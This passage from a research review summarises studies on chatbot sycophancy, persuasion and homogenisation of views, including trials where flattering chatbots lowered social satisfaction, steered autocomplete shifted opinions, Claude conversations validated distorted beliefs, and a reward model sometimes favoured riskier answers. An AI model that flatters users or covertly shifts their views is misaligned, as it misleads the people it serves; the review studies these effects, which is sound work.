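The shorter studies suggest how such a change might begin. People said they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from those close to them than from an AI. But those who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on both than others rated a neutral chatbot, though no higher on practical information. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). Here *d* is the difference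 between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, each about a topic they picked from a list of 16. Every topic involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm. The control group only filled in surveys at the start and end.

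The main comparison is between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots:

| Outcome | Difference, sycophantic minus neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.03) |
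| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (*d* = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (*d* = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (*d* = 0.06) |

Of the four primary outcomes that Ibrahim and colleagues named in advance, only the preference for close others changed. They detected no effect on humility, feeling understood by others or self-flattering comparison. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs replication more than the others do. The lack of a detectable effect on self-image contrasts with the inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found after one conversation. People in the sycophantic group tended to rate themselves above people they knew, but the difference (*d* = 0.11) could be due to chance.

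People in the sycophantic group felt surer of their views than those with the challenging chatbot, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Participants increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

This is some evidence against a steady build-up of false confidence in ordinary users, but it does not test a delusional spiral, which requires the same belief to come up repeatedly. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not adapt to its user, and people could choose a new topic each time. Memory across conversations, which most of these trials also lacked, could make a belief more likely to recur.

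It is uncertain why satisfaction fell. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers did not randomise how well understood people felt, so other differences between the groups may explain that figure.

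Another possibility is that the chatbot had turned people against those they complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 more people. After a single conversation, those who used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who used a neutral one. This seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, although the two teams measured different things. It also fits the suspicion that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one.

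Language models tend to agree by default, so a second step removed any affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The trial therefore compared two artificial extremes, and the choice between two commercial chatbots may matter less.

### What an effect of 0.2 amounts to

A difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is hard for one person to notice. The average would differ by the same amount if 19 people in 100 answered one point lower and the other 81 did not change. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect.

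In a large population, this shift in average satisfaction could leave many more people unhappy. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve and 10% of a neutral chatbot's users fall below some level that counts as unhappy. If a sycophantic chatbot lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, 14% fall below that level, which is 40,000 more people per million users. This assumes the effect lasts and is the same for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that it was concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, but nobody knows whether it persists beyond three weeks.

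The estimates are also imprecise. With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error on *d* is roughly ±0.15, so the true effect on satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. The same margin applies to the null results, so an effect on humility as large as the measured effect on satisfaction is unlikely, but one half that size could easily have gone undetected. If effects of 0.2 deserve attention because so many people use chatbots, an effect of 0.1 might too.

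### Other trials lasting days or weeks

Other trials of repeated use have mostly found little difference between conditions. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways.

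The second result doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random but not the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, heavy use may cause loneliness, or both. A trial that randomly limited some people's use could help separate these explanations.

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had repeated friendly conversations with an AI and also kept a journal for a period. Their attitudes to chatbots were almost the same in both conditions (3.37 and 3.40), and the data were about six times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the hypothesis of a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the chatbot's style had no effect on emotional well-being, and they cite several studies of similar length with consistent results.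 In one of these, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but did not feel better as a result.

Few of these weeks-long trials measured whether people's beliefs about the world became more or less accurate. They mostly tracked loneliness, dependence, well-being and attitudes to AI, so almost all the evidence on false beliefs comes from single conversations.

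### Which chatbot people choose

Users' preferences also shape chatbots, because developers train models on them. In the last of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, for three turns each. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so a developer would be wrong to treat their choice as a preference for better advice.

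Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred affirming chatbots to disagreeable ones, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People were also less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

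These findings are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. The ordinary chatbot in the economic tasks was already sycophantic, so the extra instructions may have made it more agreeable than people like. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found about the same average level of sycophancy, with no clear upward trend over time. Commercial models may already be close to the level users like best, which would limit the pressure to make them more flattering but create no pressure to make them less so.

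The kind of task probably matters too. People who can earn a bonus for a good decision have a reason to want counterarguments, while people describing a quarrel with a friend may mainly want sympathy. Even so, nearly half of the participants in the personal-advice study chose one of the less agreeable chatbots.

### Whether people notice agreement and discount it

In the delusional-spiral model, users who know that a chatbot may flatter them are much harder to mislead. Most participants in these trials received no such warning. After using both chatbots, 7 of the 24 students in the study by Bo and colleagues described a difference related to sycophancy. Another 5 noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. With so few students, the true share who would notice the sycophancy could be from about 15% to 50%.

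The students rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable. They said the less agreeable one gave them more alternative ideas, but several attributed this to how they had phrased their questions. People in the political experiments misjudged the chatbots more seriously, seeing the affirming ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the affirming ones had presented one-sided facts. The review *Technological folie à deux* also concludes that users typically underestimate sycophancy.

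People can recognise a chatbot's agreement when researchers ask about it directly. Participants in the three-week study rated how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them, and the ratings matched the assigned styles. But people may recognise that a chatbot is supportive without concluding that its support is little evidence that they are right.

The number puzzle tests that second step most clearly. Someone who knew that the chatbot picked examples to fit their guess would learn almost nothing from another fitting example, and would have no reason to become more confident. Yet confidence rose by 10.5 points among people who saw only fitting examples and never found the rule. The economic tasks are harder to interpret. People's views converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, but it also mentioned fewer counterarguments, so even someone who ignored its praise would have had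 less information to work with.

Experience with AI may help. The harm to students' beliefs was smaller among heavy chatbot users, and in the economic tasks, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. Neither study randomised experience, so frequent users may differ in other ways, such as technical knowledge.

Some users develop their own tests for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. People described proposing a deliberately bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object, presenting their own work as someone else's, and asking a rival system the same question. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and agreement, so the sample can't show how common such checks are. Users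 who notice flattery don't necessarily discount it. Some, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, knew that the chatbot was affirming them and wanted it to.

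## Experiments on a shared model and the range of opinions and ideas

Millions of people now get arguments, phrases and ideas from the same few models. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati and colleagues (2025) warn that this could erode differences in how people write, what they believe and how they reason. According to Grimmett, of the University of Southern California, the paper appeared as an opinion piece in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in March 2026. Its claims therefore need to be checked against trials that compare many people using the same model with people working without it. The main trials measure opinions, ideas and wording but not reasoning, so the claim about reasoning remains largely untested.

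### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw text suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers steered with a hidden prompt to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

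People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

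Convenience explains only part of this. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but those who took four to six minutes still tended to favour the view it promoted. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Only 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when they matched their own view, and 30% when they did not.

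Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people hold firm views. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and other researchers later tested more divisive questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people. On a five-point scale, participants with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than participants without one. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions.

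Autocomplete moved people's views more than a static list of the same arguments did, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, so the arguments alone don't fully account for the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. With an opinionated assistant, writers spent less effort trying to recall things to say and more on judging and elaborating on the assistant's suggestions. Someone who rejects every suggestion may still have spent most of the task thinking about the assistant's points.

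### A shift in opinion without a loss of range

These experiments measured how far people moved towards the assistant, which doesn't show whether their opinions became more alike. Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an assistant argues for 5. If each person moves up by half a point, the gap between the lowest and highest ratings is still 3. If each instead moves a fifth of the way to 5, their ratings become 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. The average shift is again half a point, but the gap has fallen to 2.4.

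People who use different assistants can also move apart. The two assisted groups in the social media experiment ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, although random assignment had made them similar at the start. So the effect on a whole population depends on whether the popular models lean the same way.

### Ordinary chatbots and political views

The researchers slanted those assistants on purpose, whereas ordinary chatbots might pull people towards the centre. According to an analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, all the chatbots tested steer users away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones, even when the chatbots have information about the user's politics. The analysis also found that, on average, Grok leans centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek lean centre-left. But a chatbot can steer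 a conversation without changing what its user believes, so measuring its effect on beliefs requires asking people.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six popular models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest travel. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens state their opinions before and after reading balanced material, questioning experts and discussing the issues in small groups.

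Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as after the deliberative polls. But on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, while it fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise may be due to chance, because the difference from the group that discussed travel was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 in the polls but stayed about the same with the chatbots (+0.03).

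The chatbots may therefore have reproduced some effects of deliberation but not its effect on disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be why, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but they did not test this. Deliberative polls also measure people's considered opinions, not whether those opinions are correct. Just over half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave.

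The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's opinions. This fits poorly with the claim that different models pull people towards different centres, but only about 40 people discussed any given topic with any given model, so the trial could easily have missed small differences.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results on economic decisions were more encouraging, because talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Part of the effect probably comes from tasks with only two options, where anyone who changes their choice must switch to the opposite one. When the researchers used people's certainty about those choices instead of the choices themselves, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

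The two trials also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other, and this gap can shrink while overall disagreement grows. Suppose two people on one side start with a view of 4 and two on the other side start with a view of 6. After talking to a chatbot, the first pair are at 3 and 6 and the second pair at 4 and 7. The gap between the pairs' averages has halved, from 2 to 1, but the standard deviation of all four views has risen from 1 to about 1.6. So a chatbot can make opinions less predictable from people's starting positions without making them more alike.

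### Chatbots instructed to change minds

Effects are clearer in trials where a chatbot is instructed to argue for a moderate or expert position. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 people discuss American support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. The chatbot argued for a centrist position with some participants and confirmed the existing views of the others. Polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower with the centrist chatbot. The effect compared with no conversation is probably smaller, because the confirming chatbot may have made people's views more extreme.

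A second experiment, with 838 people, compared the chatbot with a static text and with human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. All three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. Conversation seems to have added little to the effect, whereas autocomplete shifted people's views more than a list of arguments did.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it while remaining truthful. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% abandoned or reversed their view. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the economists'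 position.

Some of that fall would probably have occurred without the conversation. Only people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception took part, and people selected for high answers tend to give lower ones when asked again. Every group talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't separate this effect from persuasion. The researchers did assign a warning at random, so the trial can show the warning's effect. When people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, their beliefs changed up to 28% less. They also wrote more and argued back more.

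Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that, by contrast, warning autocomplete users about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. This may be because people can answer a chatbot's argument as they would an opponent's, while autocomplete places the argument inside their own sentences. The warnings also differed, and people may resist a source that sides with a rival party more than one described only as biased. A trial that gave users of both tools the same warning could separate these explanations.

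### How researchers score a set of ideas

Researchers usually measure how similar the stories or product ideas in a set are by averaging the cosine between embeddings over all pairs. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

Suppose three people's ideas have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, so the cosine for a pair is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The three pairs have cosines of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.47. An AI then suggests the idea (0.6, 0.8) to everyone. The first person moves partway towards it, to (0.8, 0.6), the second adopts it, and the third already had it. The cosines are now 0.96, 0.96 and 1, and their average rises to 0.97.

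If the suggested idea is better than the first two, two people have improved and nobody is worse off, but the group has gone from three different ideas to barely two.

Another method compares each idea with the average of all the others. For the three original ideas, this gives 0.58 instead of 0.47, because averaging cancels out some of the differences between ideas. Scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly, and a score near 0.9 from one of them doesn't necessarily mean that the ideas are almost identical.

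### Better stories that resemble one another

In Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, but those stories were also more alike. On a scale where identical stories score 100, similarity was 89.96 for stories written without AI and 90.83 for stories whose writers received one AI idea. The difference is less than one point, but scores varied so little among stories written without AI that it amounts to about half a standard deviation, judging by the published standard errors.

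*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a later paper, estimated a larger average effect. It combined six results from 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the variety of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.40 to 1.33, and the results varied with the participants' backgrounds.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI-generated ideas in five datasets. The AI's ideas were less varied in all of them, by between 0.38 and 5.54 standard deviations. The upper figure may be so large because of how the score works. Each idea's score is its average similarity to every other idea in the pool, so the scores within a large pool can lie close together, and a small difference between two pools can then equal several standard deviations. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer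 ones might produce more or less varied ideas. Audits of current models are needed to measure how similar their answers are.

A similarity score also doesn't show who changed. The average similarity between two groups could rise just as much if one gave up its style entirely as if both moved halfway, but the group that gave up its style would lose much more. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), the convergence went mostly in one direction. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises the result for Indian writers, who described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms when they wrote with AI.

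These results support Sourati and colleagues' claims about wording and ideas more strongly than the political trials support their claims about beliefs. This may be because a writer can adopt a suggested plot without giving up a view, while a person who changes sides on a policy has to abandon an existing opinion.

### When variety survives

The loss may depend on everyone receiving suggestions in the same voice. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with ideas from varied AI personas. The table compares the average similarity of stories in the two experiments.

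| AI ideas received | Doshi and Hauser (293 stories) | Varied personas (97 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.96 | 90.59 |
| One | 90.83 | 90.10 |
| Five | 90.68 | 90.23 |

When the AI ideas came from varied personas, writers who received them produced slightly less similar stories than writers who received none. The differences could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that personas increase variety, but it provides some evidence against an increase in similarity as large as the original one, which lies outside the margin of error.

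It is also uncertain whether the personas made the difference. Nearly half of the contrast between the two experiments comes from the writers without AI, whose stories were more alike in the second experiment. This left less room for the AI-assisted stories to look uniform by comparison. A trial that randomly assigned writers to varied or uniform AI ideas would avoid this problem.

How people use the model may also matter. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's first ideas with the versions they refined with AI help. In an exploratory analysis, the ideas became less varied when the model led the work or when people used a mode based on suggestions, but not when they used a mode based on questions. A question leaves people to supply the content, so different people can take it in different directions.

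The results of all these trials depend on the comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared people who received AI ideas with people who received no ideas from anyone. Outside an experiment, writers also borrow from colleagues, books and the internet. An AI could therefore reduce variety compared with working alone but preserve it compared with working in a group whose members copy one another, as it mostly did in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

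### After people stop using the assistant

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested whether people's ideas remain similar after they stop using ChatGPT, which would make the loss of variety harder to reverse. Over five days, 61 college students did creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and the rest without it. On the 7th and 30th days, when everyone worked without ChatGPT, the students who had used it no longer outperformed their own starting level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

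This would be the worst combination for users, since the harm continued after they lost the tool and its benefit. The 61 students produced 3,302 ideas, but ideas from the same student are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,302 independent ideas would be. Text length could also have distorted the scores if students had learned from ChatGPT to write longer texts. A replication would need more people and texts of equal length.

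Opinions may behave differently from writing habits. Walter could still detect his centrist chatbot's effect a month after a single six-minute conversation, though *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes the effect as weaker by then. The students had used ChatGPT for days, so the two results don't show whether writing habits last longer than opinions. They do suggest that tests made within minutes, as in the autocomplete experiments, don't reliably predict how much of the effect remains weeks later.

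## Chat logs, audits of answers and changes in public language

Experiments show how an AI system affects people over minutes or weeks, but the feedback loop would work over years and across whole populations. Researchers have looked for signs of it in chat logs, audits of chatbots' answers, and the words people publish or say in public. None of these studies randomly assigned people to use AI, so every pattern they found could have other causes.

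### Variety in people's messages

Under the lock-in model, people's ideas should lose variety as a chatbot and its users learn from each other. Qiu and colleagues tested this prediction on WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website. The records cover about a year, with a four-month gap for GPT-4. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations with near-identical openings, because most came from people using the site to run their own software.

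A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. Qiu and colleagues arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. They were most interested in the concepts they call value-laden, the 2.5% most strongly connected to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares pairs of concepts drawn at random from people's messages. For each pair, it finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* the number in that branch, then

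diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, *T*/*B* is always 1,000 and the score is 0.5. If instead 99 pairs in 100 have nothing in common and the remaining pair is the same concept twice, the average of *T*/*B* is about 10,000 and the score is only 0.33. A few very popular concepts can therefore lower the score a lot, even when most messages have little in common.

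Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. People may have begun to use the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

The second test, a regression kink design, looks for a bend in the trend on the day a new version replaces an old one. For example, diversity might fall by 0.01 a month before the change and by 0.03 a month after it. Slow changes, such as the arrival of new kinds of user, would not normally cause a bend on that exact day, so a bend suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes with available data.

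A third test measured whether individual users' messages became less varied after each version change. It followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between users, the date, the language and other factors. The table shows the results for the last GPT-3.5 update and for this third test under six measures. A *p*-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

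| Measure of diversity | Bend at the last GPT-3.5 update | Effect of version changes on individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts (main measure) | Down, *p* < 0.05 | Down, *p* = 0.07 |
| Lineage, all concepts | Down, *p* < 0.05 | Down, *p* = 0.50 |
| Lineage, without templated messages | Down, *p* = 0.15 | Down, *p* = 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | Down, *p* = 0.41 | Down, *p* = 0.98 |
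| Topic entropy, value-laden | Up, *p* = 0.06 | Down, *p* < 0.05 |
| Overlap of topics between conversations, value-laden | Down, *p* = 0.63 | Down, *p* < 0.05 |

The user-level results seem weaker than the moderate support for their hypothesis that Qiu and colleagues describe. All six point downwards, but they come from the same messages, so they are not independent. The two significant results also use measures that Qiu and colleagues treat as secondary because these measures ignore how closely topics are related. The evidence from an earlier GPT-3.5 update is stronger, since the bend there was significant across the measures.

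### What else a new version changes

Even a clear bend would not show that a model had learned its users' opinions and repeated them, because a new version also differs in its abilities, its style and the requests it refuses. If it declined political questions more often, people would ask fewer of them, and the variety of value-laden concepts could fall without anyone changing their mind. With only three dates, a school holiday or an election campaign that began near one of them could also account for a good part of the result. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to such coincidences and call their findings early-stage evidence.

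OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations. The test assumes only that they resemble the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI did train on. The test also measures only what people write about, so someone who asks for help with an essay on religion adds a religious concept to the data regardless of their own faith.

A company could settle much of this by randomly keeping some users on the old version for a few months. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers. Either experiment would need to use current systems, because WildChat covers models from before ChatGPT began curating memories of its users in the background.

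### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

More recent logs provide some evidence about whether users' beliefs are accurate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. The ratings covered the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs and whether the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

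About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking the chatbot for revealing a conspiracy. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations daily.

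The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

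Distortion mostly came from the AI validating what users already believed, which happened far more often than the AI inventing false information. In most groups of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the exchange continued, with users seeking confirmation and building on it. This resembles the process in the delusional-spiral model. But the researchers looked only at conversations they had already flagged. A conversation in which a user raised a strange idea and soon dropped it was probably less likely to be flagged, so these figures can't show how often a doubtful belief grows once someone mentions it.

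The rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person chose "moderate". Because severe cases are so rare, even a few false alarms matter. If the AI wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure. On the other hand, the first screening step missed about a tenth of relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation separately, so they would miss anyone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude.

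### A rise in the feedback data

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025. People also talked more about sensitive subjects, but the share rose within those subjects too.

The increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months. A change caused by the models alone would probably have appeared at once. Users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback.

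Better models could even produce such a rise without causing more harm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 rated conversations involve a distorted belief and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model prevents 300 of those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share of the same 10 rises from 1% to 1.4%.

User ratings can also influence the AI, since Anthropic can train on rated conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted against their own values or judgement, probably because they often said they regretted it. So people seem to give lower ratings when an AI's advice visibly goes wrong, but not when they have adopted a false belief and still hold it.

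A thumbs-up covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so the ratings don't show that users prefer to be misled. But a developer who rewarded well-rated conversations without checking them would reinforce some false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher and did not reliably discourage such answers. The researchers had chosen the test prompts to provoke bad replies, so the test shows a weakness in the scoring but not how often it matters in practice.

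### How varied chatbots' answers are

Audits examine chatbots' answers but not their users. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims in the answers of 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each model about 155 topics in 200 ways. Another language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program then grouped claims with the same meaning.

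The score, Hill–Shannon diversity, converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally common claims. Four equally common claims score 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the score drops to about 1.2.

Every model scored lower for variety than a Google search. The first 40 search results per topic averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, which is 15.7% lower. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but that figure is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.

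GPT-5 is also the best case. The average model scored about 940 when answering from memory and about 1,600 with text retrieved from the web. Search results were about three times as varied as the average model's answers without retrieval. The true gaps are probably larger, because 40 pages cover only a small part of the material on the web about a topic.

This compares what a large group of people could learn from each source, not what one person would. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks about it in 200 ways, and a single chatbot answer may well contain more distinct facts than a single webpage. The gap matters when millions of people ask about the same subject and get mostly the same information.

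Wright and colleagues found that small models produced more varied claims than large ones. They suggest that large models memorise more and therefore give more predictable answers. But small models probably also make more mistakes, which would make their claims look more varied because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true.

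Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones. This was true of the OpenAI models and of most of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, but not of Alibaba's Qwen. The increase is some evidence that training on AI-written text has not yet caused serious model collapse in commercial models, because collapse should have made newer versions less varied. It doesn't rule out a slower loss of variety that developers have offset with better data or training. Newer models' answers may also be more varied simply because they are more detailed.

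Web retrieval increased variety more for topics connected with the United States than for those of most other countries, perhaps because the researchers searched from a US location. For five of eight other countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition, and for none did they reflect the local edition significantly more. All the requests were in English, so people who ask in other languages may get different answers. Wright and colleagues warn that retrieval could stop helping if AI-written text comes to dominate the pages that models retrieve.

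### Whether different chatbots give the same answer

Asking several chatbots can give people more variety only if the chatbots' answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per model to each request. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

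Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, though models from one company presumably share much of their training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, are too low a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they looked at pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

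In the original study, 61% of all pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from the answers addressing the same question.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, a larger one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the content of the original answers, they found that 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% involved weaving, which is hardly more varied than the pattern Jiang and colleagues described. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes answers look more uniform than most of those topics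 would.

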